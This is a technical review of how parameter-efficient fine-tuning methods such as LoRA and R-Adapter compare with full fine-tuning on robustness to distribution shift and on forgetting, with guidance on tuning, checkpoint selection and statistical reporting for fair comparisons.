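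A PEFT advantage as large as the one on CLIP should have been visible here. But the paper shows ID accuracy only as curves and fits no baseline, so we can't calculate ρ for each method from its results. Full fine-tuning may have had the highest OOD accuracy because it also had the highest ID accuracy, and linear probing may have done worst because it learned the task least well. A PEFT method with slightly lower ID and OOD accuracy than full fine-tuning could still have had a small positive ρ.

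The comparison also evaluates each method at the point in training where its OOD accuracy is highest, which a user could not identify without labelled OOD data. This probably matters little here because OOD accuracy declined only slightly afterwards. With CLIP, full fine-tuning can greatly reduce accuracy on distant shifts, so the same procedure could hide most of the difference between methods.

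The study's average OOD accuracies can mislead when used to compare training domains. Models fine-tuned on quick drawings averaged 72%, compared with 64% for models fine-tuned on real photographs. This is probably because the two averages cover different test sets, not because drawings are better training material for recognising objects in general. The models trained on drawings were tested on photographs, which resemble the pretraining images, while the models trained on photographs were tested on drawings. The comparison between fine-tuning methods doesn't have this problem, since each method was tested on the same combinations of domains.

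### R-Adapter, shift by shift

Kim and colleagues designed R-Adapter to combine PEFT with weight interpolation. It adds a linear layer after each attention and feed-forward block in both of CLIP's encoders, the one for images and the one for text. If X is the output of a pretrained block and W is the added matrix, the new output is

h(X) = X + XW

During training, R-Adapter randomly switches off 20% of the added layers and keeps a running average of their weights. After training, it multiplies the averaged weights W by α = 0.5 and merges the result into the neighbouring pretrained layer. This performs weight interpolation without storing two full models.

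R-Adapter also has its own contrastive loss, which trains the model to match each image with its captions. The loss treats all captions for the same class as correct and adds a margin that pushes wrong pairs further apart. In the main experiment, R-Adapter trained 20.5 million weights, many more than most PEFT methods train.

The table shows results for CLIP ViT-B/16 after training on all of ImageNet. FLYP is a form of full fine-tuning that updates both encoders with the same kind of contrastive loss as CLIP's pretraining.

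| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 48.3 | 54.0 | 50.1 | 58.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 80.7 | 70.4 | 64.0 | 45.1 | 49.1 | 35.2 | 52.8 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 81.7 | 72.1 | 73.5 | 50.3 | 58.2 | 47.6 | 60.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, interpolated | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 53.9 | 57.3 | 52.2 | 63.0 |
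| FLYP | 82.6 | 73.0 | 71.4 | 48.1 | 58.7 | 49.6 | 60.2 |
| FLYP, interpolated | 82.9 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 53.0 | 60.8 | 52.3 | 63.1 |
| R-Adapter | 82.0 | 73.6 | 79.1 | 53.9 | 59.7 | 57.5 | 64.8 |

On average, full fine-tuning is 5.6 points less accurate than the zero-shot model on the shifted images, but the gap varies by dataset. Full fine-tuning is 8.5 points more accurate on ImageNetV2 and 14.9 points less accurate on ImageNet-A. The fully fine-tuned model is therefore a better choice than the zero-shot one for new images that resemble ImageNet.

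R-Adapter's lead over full fine-tuning varies just as much, from 3.2 points on ImageNetV2 to 22.3 on ImageNet-A. Part of the 3.2-point lead comes from R-Adapter's higher ID accuracy rather than from greater robustness. The ImageNetV2 line of Andreassen and colleagues predicts 71.3% for R-Adapter and 69.6% for full fine-tuning, a difference of 1.7 points, or about half of the lead.

Interpolated full fine-tuning is a fairer comparison for R-Adapter, since both methods use interpolation. R-Adapter's average lead is then only 1.8 points, and most of it comes from ImageNet-A, where R-Adapter is 5.3 points better. It is 2.4 points better on ObjectNet and less than one point better on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, and the two models tie on ImageNet-Sketch. Without ImageNet-A, the average lead would be 0.9 points. Some of the lead on ImageNet-A may also reflect R-Adapter's extra 0.3 points of ID accuracy,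 because ImageNet-A accuracy rises steeply with ImageNet accuracy.

With a larger CLIP model, R-Adapter and interpolated full fine-tuning both score 86.8% on ImageNet, so they can be compared at equal ID accuracy. Kim and colleagues report an OOD average of 78.9% for R-Adapter and 76.9% for full fine-tuning, a lead of two points. But the five scores they list for R-Adapter average 77.9%. Unless one of those scores is a misprint, the lead is about 0.9 points, with R-Adapter 0.6 points behind on ImageNet-Sketch and 2.5 ahead on ImageNet-A.

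This result differs from that of Mai and colleagues, who found full fine-tuning ahead after interpolation. But R-Adapter changes several things at once, so its lead does not show that training fewer weights helps.

### Where R-Adapter's gain comes from

Kim and colleagues tested the parts of R-Adapter separately on CLIP ViT-B/32, which divides images into larger patches. The OOD averages again cover five shifts.

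| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.4 | 48.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 75.9 | 44.2 |
| Full fine-tuning, interpolated | 76.6 | 52.4 |
| AdaptFormer | 77.2 | 48.5 |
| RepAdapter | 77.2 | 48.3 |
| R-Adapter's added layers alone | 77.5 | 47.7 |
| Complete R-Adapter | 77.7 | 54.3 |

The added layers alone have 3.5 points higher OOD accuracy than full fine-tuning, but lower than the zero-shot model. Adding only interpolation raises their OOD accuracy by 5.8 points, to 53.5%, and slightly lowers ID accuracy. Adding only random switching raises OOD accuracy by 1.9 points. All the changes together raise it by 6.6 points, less than the sum of these two gains, so the effects overlap.

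Even the 3.5-point lead of the added layers may not come from freezing the pretrained weights. Kim and colleagues trained all three adapter designs with a contrastive loss, but the full fine-tuning result comes from the conventional procedure. On ViT-B/16, FLYP, which also uses a contrastive loss, raised the OOD average of full fine-tuning by 7.4 points while training more weights (149.6 million instead of 86.7 million).

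Changing only the loss can matter as much. When Kim and colleagues kept the margin but counted only one caption per image as correct, R-Adapter's OOD accuracy fell from 54.3% to 47.0%, while its ID accuracy fell by only half a point. A comparison of PEFT with full fine-tuning should therefore use the same loss for both.

### Does a zero-shot starting model favour PEFT?

CLIP starts with high accuracy on shifted images, which full fine-tuning can reduce. The ImageNet-21k network in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* needed a newly trained final layer before it could classify DomainNet images, so its OOD accuracy could only rise at first. This difference may explain why PEFT had a large advantage in the CLIP study and none in the other. Neither study tested this explanation by changing only the starting model.

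Kumar and colleagues already showed that the starting checkpoint can change how the methods rank. In their study, linear probing was much better than full fine-tuning on DomainNet, but it was the worst method on that dataset when training started from the ImageNet-21k network.

But starting from a zero-shot classifier does not guarantee an advantage for PEFT. On ImageNet-RIB, the benchmark built from ImageNet variants, LoRA usually did worse than full fine-tuning on CLIP models that began with their zero-shot final layer. The experiments support the claim that the checkpoint matters, but the narrower claim that a zero-shot start favours PEFT is still a conjecture and has some evidence against it.

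### Does PEFT help more when training data are scarce?

Training fewer weights might limit overfitting when there are few examples. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) supports this for detecting manipulated images, a different task from ordinary image classification. On a large training set from several sources, fully fine-tuning DINOv3, a vision model pretrained without labels, scored 2.1 F1 points lower than using LoRA. The paper describes full fine-tuning as collapsing when data is scarce. It attributes LoRA's advantage to preserving the general features learned in pretraining, but the results do not directly show that this is the cause.

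The amount of training data probably doesn't explain why the two main classification studies disagree. Mai and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 images. DomainNet has 586,575 images in six domains, or about 98,000 per domain before setting any aside for testing. The training sets were therefore roughly similar in size on average.

Training all the weights on little data does not always harm robustness. Kim and colleagues compared methods on CLIP ViT-B/16 with 16 images per ImageNet class. CLIPood, which trained 86.7 million weights, reached 71.6% ID accuracy and averaged 60.4% on the four shifts that Mai and colleagues used. A version of RepAdapter with 0.27 million trained weights reached 71.9% ID accuracy and the same average on the shifts. However, CLIPood differs from ordinary full fine-tuning. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025)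 describes it as combining a margin-based loss with an average of models from different stages of training.

Poor settings can also look like overfitting. Mai and colleagues compared DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, with a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, using 1,000 training images per task. On aerial scene classification, full fine-tuning reached 81.6% with the ImageNet-21k network but only 25.9% with DINOv2. LoRA reached 85.9% with the ImageNet-21k network and 84.2% with DINOv2.

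Mai and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning of DINOv2 overfits more easily. But the Houlsby adapter also fell from 86.5% to 24.5%, although it added at most 1.5% to the network's parameter count. They attribute this drop to the adapter's position in the network. A learning rate that was too high for DINOv2 could explain both failures. The lowest rate in their search was 0.001, ten times the rate that *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* used for full fine-tuning on DomainNet. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with lower rates.

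Results on chest X-rays make it less likely that DINO models are unsuited to full fine-tuning. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on three datasets, using AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. With a vision transformer, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 1.3 to 2.2 points when starting from DINOv2 and by 4.1 to 5.1 points when starting from DINOv3. These gaps reflect how well the methods learn the task, not how robust they are. An experimenter using such data would have to correct for LoRA's weaker fit before comparing robustness.

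### Do the methods differ only on some kinds of shift?

The type of shift affects the size of the gap. Kim and colleagues found that the same two ViT-B/16 models differ by 3.2 points on ImageNetV2 and 22.3 points on ImageNet-A. Only the test images change, so differences in checkpoint, loss or tuning between studies cannot explain this variation.

However, the type of shift does not explain why PEFT had no advantage on DomainNet. DomainNet's sketches and paintings differ greatly from photographs, so PEFT should have had an advantage there if distance from the training images were enough to produce one. With CLIP, the gap between R-Adapter and full fine-tuning is large on ImageNet-R, which also contains artistic renditions.

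Adversarial attacks gave a different result from natural shifts, even with the same pretrained network. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* tested each model on images altered slightly to mislead it, and found that accuracy on these images rose early in fine-tuning and then fell. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, it peaked at about 25% and ended at about 10% for several methods, while accuracy on unaltered images reached about 90%.

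They then measured the area under the curve of each method's best combinations of ordinary and adversarial accuracy. BitFit had the largest area on CIFAR-10, at 0.21 compared with 0.11 for full fine-tuning. Compacter had the largest on Caltech-256, at 0.34 compared with 0.26 for full fine-tuning, but LoRA had only 0.23. Some PEFT methods can therefore improve robustness to attacks without improving it on DomainNet, and results for one PEFT method may not apply to another.

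### How much of the disagreement comes from tuning?

Differences in tuning have the strongest experimental support as a cause of large apparent gaps. The evidence includes the learning-rate experiment of Wortsman and colleagues and a result on ImageNet-RIB, where better settings for full fine-tuning removed nearly all of LoRA's lead.

The two main classification studies also differed in how they tuned the methods. Mai and colleagues report one learning rate for their robustness experiment, while the DomainNet study used a grid search to choose settings for each method. Better tuning may have helped full fine-tuning keep up with PEFT on DomainNet, but this is an inference, because the studies also used different checkpoints.

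Sensitivity to the learning rate may depend on the checkpoint. In a further test on DomainNet, the researchers fine-tuned with LoRA on real photographs at four learning rates from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻³. OOD accuracy differed across the learning rates early in training but converged by the end. They did not report the same test for full fine-tuning, the method for which the learning rate mattered most on CLIP.

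The size of a PEFT module can also change the result. *Fine Tuning without Catastrophic Forgetting via Selective Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet at LoRA ranks from 4 to 256 and found that robustness tended to fall as the rank rose. By contrast, R-Adapter's OOD average with 16 images per class stayed at 61.6% from rank 1 to rank 8 and rose to 62.4% with full-rank matrices. R-Adapter's interpolation and weight averaging may have offset the effect of a higher rank, but Kim and colleagues did not test that.

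*Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) addresses the learning-rate problem by running full fine-tuning and LoRA on CLIP over the same grid of rates. It argues that the size of the updates can itself move a model away from its pretrained state, so a gap between the methods need not come from LoRA's restriction on the weights. A shared grid makes this easier to examine, but comparing the methods at each rate separately could still mislead, since LoRA usually needs a higher rate to learn the task equally well. For example, the rates chosen in the DomainNet study were 10⁻⁴ for full fine-tuning and between 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA.

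## Does low-rank fine-tuning preserve more only because it learns less?

LoRA may fit the fine-tuning data less closely than full fine-tuning because its low rank gives it too little capacity for the task, or because the experimenter chose a learning rate or training time that kept it from learning as much as it could. Only the limited capacity is a property of the method. If poor settings are the cause, a better-tuned LoRA model would learn more and might also lose more of what it gained from pretraining.

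### What the rank restricts

Most software multiplies LoRA's correction BA by a scaling factor, so a pretrained weight matrix W₀ becomes

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where r is the rank and α is a constant that the experimenter sets. For an input x, the matrix A first reduces x to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. If r is 16 and the input has 4,096 values, the input can vary in at least 4,080 independent directions without affecting the correction. But the rank does not limit the size of the correction in the other directions, so a low-rank update can still change a model a great deal.

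Full fine-tuning usually makes changes of much higher rank than LoRA does. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) subtracted a language model's pretrained weights from its fully fine-tuned weights and found that explaining 90% of the variance in the difference required a rank 10 to 100 times that typically used in LoRA. This doesn't prove that the task needs such a high rank, since full fine-tuning may miss a low-rank solution.

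Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a research article from an AI company, gives a rough way to estimate whether LoRA has enough capacity for a dataset. Earlier work found that networks can store about two bits per parameter, and memorising a typical text dataset takes at most about one bit per token (a word or part of a word). If LoRA adapts every layer of Llama-2-7B, the model in Biderman and colleagues' study, it trains about 40 million parameters at rank 16 and 640 million at rank 256, which can store about 80 million and 1.3 billion bits respectively. The study's smallest dataset, at 73 million tokens, would just fit at rank 16, while 20 billion tokens of Python code would need about 16 times the capacity of rank 256.

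The estimate correctly predicts that LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning on the 20 billion tokens. It works less well on the small dataset, where rank 64 should have had ample capacity but scored 41.7% on a programming test after four passes through the data, compared with 47.0% for full fine-tuning. Either the estimate is too crude or something other than capacity limited LoRA's performance.

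Several settings can affect how well LoRA learns. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best learning rates were about ten times those of full fine-tuning, and that LoRA was more sensitive to the learning rate. When they tuned on instruction data, none of the other learning rates they tried brought LoRA within 10% of its best score. With full fine-tuning, two other rates came that close to its own best score for code, and three did for mathematics. The choice of layers also matters. Thinking Machines found that adapting only the attention layers at rank 256 worked worse than adapting only the feed-forward layers at rank 128, although both trained about the same number of parameters.

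### Learning and forgetting in code and mathematics

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using both continued pretraining and instruction tuning for each. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text or code from the domain. Instruction tuning used 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers, or 103 million tokens of mathematical ones, for 1 to 16 epochs. They ran full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, after searching for a good learning rate for each method.

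They measured learning by accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, where a higher average means the model retained more.

Retention in this sense is only an analogy for OOD accuracy, because it concerns performance on other tasks, not on shifted data for the same task. How much school science a model remembers may not predict how well it writes programs for unfamiliar problems. In image experiments by Andreassen and colleagues, mixing in pretraining data preserved accuracy on the old task but did not keep effective robustness higher on the new one.

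But the two comparisons have the same structure: learning corresponds to ID accuracy and retention to OOD accuracy, so a method can retain more just by learning less. Biderman and colleagues therefore plotted retention against learning for each training duration. The table gives pairs of points from these curves, all with LoRA at rank 256. The two code pairs have nearly equal learning, and the two mathematics pairs have nearly equal retention.

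| Training data | Method and duration | Learning | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | LoRA, 20 billion tokens | 22.4% | 61.7% |
| | Full, 4 billion tokens | 21.8% | 59.9% |
| Code, instruction tuning | LoRA, 4 epochs | 49.8% | 63.1% |
| | Full, 8 epochs | 49.7% | 44.6% |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | LoRA, 16 billion tokens | 20.3% | 62.0% |
| | Full, 20 billion tokens | 29.3% | 61.8% |
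| Mathematics, instruction tuning | LoRA, 4 epochs | 62.5% | 59.9% |
| | Full, 2 epochs | 64.1% | 59.9% |

On code, LoRA retained more than full fine-tuning when both had learned about the same amount, by 18.5 points after instruction tuning but only 1.8 after continued pretraining. At the end of continued pretraining, after 20 billion tokens, full fine-tuning had retained 7.2 points less than LoRA but had reached 26.3% on HumanEval. Comparing LoRA with an earlier full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned about as much removes about three quarters of that gap. The remaining 1.8 points are weak evidence of a real difference because they come from one training run per method.

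On mathematics, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off. In continued pretraining, it learned nine points more than LoRA with almost the same retention. In instruction tuning, the two methods' trade-off curves lie close together, and lower-rank LoRA mostly just learns less and retains more. At rank 64, for instance, LoRA scored 62.4% on GSM8K, 1.7 points below full fine-tuning after two epochs, and 60.8% on retention, 0.9 points above it.

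The 18.5-point gap on code instruction tuning is large enough to need a closer look. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of up to eight points either side, and equal scores do not guarantee equal skill. Retention also fell quickly during full fine-tuning. After four epochs, full fine-tuning scored 47.0% on HumanEval with 51.2% retention, and using that checkpoint would reduce LoRA's advantage to 11.9 points. Stopping even earlier would not have closed the gap, because retention under full fine-tuning was already down to 59.5% after one epoch, below LoRA's 63.1% after four.

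Ordinary regularisation did not close the gap between full and low-rank fine-tuning either. Biderman and colleagues tried two strengths each of weight decay and attention dropout, which randomly switches off part of the attention computation during training. With either technique, the model learned and forgot about as much as it did in plain full fine-tuning.

On Tülu-v2-mix, a broader set of instructions and conversations, which method retained more depended on training time. After two epochs, full fine-tuning retained 66.0% and LoRA between 64.9% and 65.3%, depending on its rank. After six epochs, full fine-tuning retained the least, at 62.1%. Full fine-tuning generally did best after two epochs and LoRA after four, so comparing both after six would have favoured LoRA.

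### Lowering the learning rate of full fine-tuning

Biderman and colleagues vary the training time in their curves, but they use a single learning rate per method for a given dataset and rank, chosen for how well the model learned. The curves therefore show only part of the full fine-tuning frontier.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced the earlier result in a similar training setting when each method used only the learning rate that was best for learning. When the researchers also tried lower rates, full fine-tuning learned less and forgot less, just as LoRA had. They report that they could always find a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that learned more and forgot less than LoRA. Full fine-tuning also generally had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting on GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, where both methods used the same optimiser as in pretraining.

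This is the strongest evidence against the view that low rank inherently gives a better trade-off. It also agrees with the CLIP experiments of Wortsman and colleagues, in which a lower learning rate preserved much more OOD accuracy with almost no loss of ID accuracy. Even so, a user who can do only a few runs may still find it easier to get good retention from LoRA.

Low rank also doesn't fully explain how much a PEFT method forgets. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other methods in 12 settings, choosing each method's learning rate by its performance on the new task. LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in nine of the settings. PiSSA also trains a low-rank update, but it often forgot more than LoRA even at the same learning rate. PiSSA differs mainly in starting from the largest components of the pretrained weights, so the update's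 starting point seems to matter as well as its rank.

### When LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning

If LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning, experimenters can compare what the two methods retain without correcting for a difference in fit. Thinking Machines tested when LoRA matches full fine-tuning, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. They tuned the learning rate for each condition and measured learning by log loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the correct text.

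On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, high-rank LoRA learned as quickly as full fine-tuning and reached about the same loss. To do so, it had to adapt all the layers, especially the feed-forward ones, and have more capacity than the dataset required. When it ran out of capacity, its loss kept falling, but more slowly than with full fine-tuning.

A search over 14 models found that LoRA's best learning rate was 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. Thinking Machines attribute this to LoRA's matrix product BA being harder to optimise than a full matrix. A large batch can therefore make LoRA learn less even when it has enough capacity, but experimenters can avoid this by using small batches, which worked best for both methods.

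In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for correct answers, even rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines estimate that each attempt at a problem provides about one bit of information. Their experiment made 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems, which would provide about 320,000 bits, while rank-1 LoRA had about three million parameters.

These results show that LoRA can learn as much as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines measured only loss and reward on the new task, so the results leave open whether LoRA still forgets less when it learns as much.

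### What equal learning leaves of the retention gap

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared how much the two methods forget when they learn a task equally well. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks until LoRA and full fine-tuning had equivalent accuracy. They then tested how well each model still predicted hidden words in a sample of its pretraining data. LoRA had forgotten less on every task, and the researchers attributed this to LoRA itself rather than to a weaker fit. They call this measure out-of-distribution performance, but it measures performance on the pretraining task, not OOD accuracy as defined here.

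Their other experiments weaken that conclusion. On MNLI, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning when its learning rate was high, although test accuracy showed no clear relationship with forgetting. Setting the scaling constant α to 8 at every rank gave the same task accuracy as setting it to twice the rank, but caused much more forgetting. LoRA can therefore forget different amounts while learning the task equally well. The MNLI experiment also varied only LoRA's learning rate and compared the results with a single fully fine-tuned model, so a lower rate might have improved retention for full fine-tuning too.

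Shuttleworth and colleagues traced much of LoRA's forgetting to what they call intruder dimensions. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple components, each with a direction and a strength. Full fine-tuning mostly made small changes to the strongest pretrained components, while LoRA added intruder dimensions, which are strong new components in directions unlike any of the old ones. When the researchers weakened the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix of a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, forgetting fell by 33.3% and test accuracy by only 0.1%. That part of the forgetting was therefore unnecessary for the task, and a better-designed update could avoid it.

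*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) likewise found that plain LoRA lost substantial accuracy on earlier tasks while learning a new one. Adding a penalty on changes to weights that mattered for the earlier tasks recovered about four percentage points. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting further but made the model learn less, or learn more slowly.

Training on several tasks in sequence has given conflicting results. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks one after another, LoRA lost accuracy on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning. They merged each LoRA update into the model before starting the next task, so the new components accumulated. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the opposite with BERT. Average forgetting of earlier tasks was 0.6 percentage points for LoRA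 and 19.9 for full fine-tuning.

But in the BERT experiment, full fine-tuning still finished with higher average accuracy, at 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA. Since it also forgot much more, it must have learned the tasks considerably better. Forgetting here means losing accuracy gained during fine-tuning, so a model that learned less had less accuracy to lose. LoRA's low forgetting in this experiment is therefore poor evidence that it protects knowledge better.

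### A verdict that changed with the learning rate

Alderete and colleagues' October 2026 comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning on prompt safety shows how easily poor tuning can look like limited capacity. They first set the learning rates in advance, at 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, based on the ten-to-one ratio that Biderman and colleagues had reported. On the encoder, full fine-tuning's ID accuracy was 2.06 points higher than LoRA's, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.17 to 2.95. Because the interval crossed their two-point margin, the test could not establish either that the methods were equivalent or that they differed by more than the margin.

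They then trained the encoder at six learning rates for each method, with five random seeds per rate, and chose the best rate on separate validation data. For both methods, the best rate was a quarter of the original. At the original rate, LoRA's validation accuracy was 3.4 points below its best, while full fine-tuning's was only 0.2 points below.

With the selected rates, the inconclusive result became the equivalence described earlier. Over 15 seeds, LoRA averaged 84.45% and full fine-tuning averaged 84.07%. LoRA had rank 16 before and after tuning, so limited capacity cannot explain its original deficit. The ratio between the two learning rates was also ten to one both times, so copying the usual ratio is not enough if the rates themselves are wrong for the model. Tuning also reduced the standard deviation between LoRA's runs from 1.99 to 0.65 points.

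*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect among versions of LoRA. It compared plain LoRA with nine variants whose designers had reported substantial improvements. After a search over learning rate, batch size, rank and training time, the best results from the ten methods were within 1–2% of one another.

Alderete and colleagues found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in ID accuracy after tuning, but they measured OOD accuracy only at the original learning rates. At those rates, LoRA on the encoder was 5.8 points behind full fine-tuning on WildJailbreak. LoRA was poorly tuned in that comparison, so the gap does not show that it is less robust. Equal ID accuracy after tuning also does not show that the OOD gap would close.

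## How should a fine-tuning comparison be run and reported?

Alderete and colleagues reached a different conclusion about LoRA's ID accuracy after tuning its learning rate, and many of the OOD results above could change for the same reason. A fair comparison changes only the fine-tuning method, tunes each method equally well, and compares models at the same ID accuracy.

### One checkpoint, one dataset, one output layer

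All methods should start from the same checkpoint, train on the same examples with the same loss, and produce answers in the same way. Any new final layer should start from the same values for every method. In the experiments described above, changing any one of the checkpoint, the loss or the output layer changed OOD accuracy by several points, sometimes by more than switching between PEFT and full fine-tuning did.

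Starting every method from the same checkpoint makes a comparison fair, but the result may not hold for other checkpoints. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared linear probing with full fine-tuning on Office-Home, a set of object pictures in four styles. Each model was tested on a style absent from its fine-tuning data. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet labels, linear probing averaged 67.9% accuracy and full fine-tuning 65.5%. With a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels, linear probing averaged 43.4% and full fine-tuning 57.3%. Any second checkpoint should therefore come from a different kind of pretraining.

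### Equal searches on different grids

Each method should get the same number of trials, but not the same list of learning rates, since LoRA usually needs higher rates than full fine-tuning. Some LoRA variants need rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than LoRA itself, according to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026). A shared list would leave at least one method with few usable settings. The researcher should center each method's range on rates known to work for it, and extend the range if the best rate is at its edge.

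For PEFT, the search should also cover the rank or adapter size. If full fine-tuning gets 20 combinations of learning rate and duration, LoRA should get 20 combinations of learning rate, duration and rank, not 20 for each rank. Regularisation can matter as much as size. In their benchmark of 19 image tasks, Mai and colleagues found that the drop path rate, which controls how often training randomly skips parts of the network, was particularly important, and that setting it to zero significantly lowered accuracy.

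Work in domain generalisation, a related field that studies how to train a model on several distributions so that it works on a new one, shows how much a well-tuned baseline can change a comparison. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who introduced DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tuned ordinary training and eight specialised algorithms with 20 random trials each. Ordinary training beat the best published averages on all four datasets where they made that comparison, and no specialised algorithm beat it by more than a point on average. Careful tuning was only one of the likely reasons, since they also used a larger network and stronger data augmentation.

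### Why OOD data should not choose the settings

The researcher should choose the learning rate, stopping point and rank by accuracy on ID validation data. Choosing them by OOD accuracy uses information that a user facing an unknown shift would not have. It can also change which method scores highest, as this comparison from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz shows. The figures are average OOD accuracies over seven datasets, and invariant risk minimisation is one of the specialised algorithms.

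| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training distributions | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Data from the test distribution | 68.9 | 69.2 |

The reversal comes entirely from one dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the relation between a digit's colour and its label changes under the shift. On that dataset, access to the test distribution raised accuracy from 51.8% to 70.2% for invariant risk minimisation, but only from 52.0% to 58.5% for ordinary training. Over the other six datasets, ordinary training would still lead by 1.8 points.

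Choosing a method's settings on OOD data helps most when its OOD accuracy depends strongly on them. In a comparison on CLIP, full fine-tuning could well be the most sensitive method, so the bias does not necessarily favour PEFT.

Some of the benefit of trying more settings is luck. Suppose all of a method's settings are equally good and chance moves each measured OOD accuracy by a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of 5 settings will look about 0.6 points better than it is, and the best of 20 about 0.9. A method with more trials will therefore tend to look better even if none of its settings is better.

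The size of the bias varies. On four groups of test distributions, Yu and colleagues found that selection on test data raised average accuracy by between 0.07 and 1.26 points. The 1.26-point gain fell to 0.72 points when one setting had to serve three test distributions instead of one. They also warn that researchers can leak the same information by narrowing the search range after seeing OOD results, so researchers should report their search ranges and how they chose them.

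Selecting settings on ID data is risky because two settings with almost the same ID accuracy can have very different OOD accuracy. A researcher can reduce this risk without OOD data, for instance by choosing the lowest learning rate whose ID accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. A fine-tuning method should include such a rule, fixed before the OOD test.

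The researcher should report both the models selected on ID data and the full fine-tuning frontier, separately. The selected models show what performance a user would get. The frontier, which uses OOD accuracy, shows whether full fine-tuning could have matched PEFT at all.

### Saving and plotting every run

The researcher should save checkpoints from early in each run to the end and test all of them on the ID data and on every shift. They should then plot OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for every checkpoint of every run and mark the selected models. The extra points trace the frontier, provide models at matching ID accuracies and show any downward trend within a run. They require some storage and testing but no further training.

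Weight interpolation should be available to all methods, with the same mixing coefficients, or to none. The same goes for related techniques, such as averaging weights from several stages of training or predictions from several models. Otherwise a gain from averaging can look like a gain from training fewer weights.

### What the report should contain

| Item | What to give |
|---|---|
| Set-up | Checkpoint, data, loss, output layer, search ranges, number of trials and selection rule |
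| Accuracy | ID accuracy, and OOD accuracy for each shift separately |
| ρ | The reference models, the scale of the fit, R² and the typical distance of reference models from the line |
| τ | The change in OOD accuracy from the selected fully fine-tuned model |
| Matched gap | The difference in OOD accuracy at equal ID accuracy, and the range of ID accuracies over which it holds |
| Uncertainty | Intervals that cover both training seeds and test examples |

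Averages over shifts can accompany the separate results but not replace them, since a large gain on one shift can hide losses on others.

Seeds and test examples are separate sources of error. A standard deviation over seeds measures how much the result would vary if someone trained the models again, but not how much it would vary with different test examples. The bootstrap can account for both if the researcher resamples seeds and test examples together, uses the same examples for both methods, and recalculates the matched gap each time. If examples come in groups, such as patches from one slide or questions about one passage, the researcher should resample whole groups.

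The hyperparameter search also introduces chance, because one method may happen to draw better settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore repeated their whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, which meant training 45,900 networks. Few groups could do that for large models, but researchers can at least report whether their intervals include variation from the search.

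### Showing that two methods are equally robust

Suppose the 95% interval for LoRA's OOD accuracy minus full fine-tuning's runs from −1 to +3 points. The difference is not statistically significant, since the interval contains zero. But the interval also contains a three-point advantage for LoRA, so the experiment does not show that the methods are equal. Noisier experiments produce wider intervals, so treating non-significance as equality would make a finding of equality most likely in the noisiest experiments.

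An equivalence test like the one Alderete and colleagues used avoids this problem because it requires the whole 90% interval to lie within a margin chosen in advance. Ideally, the margin is the smallest difference that would change a user's choice of method. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

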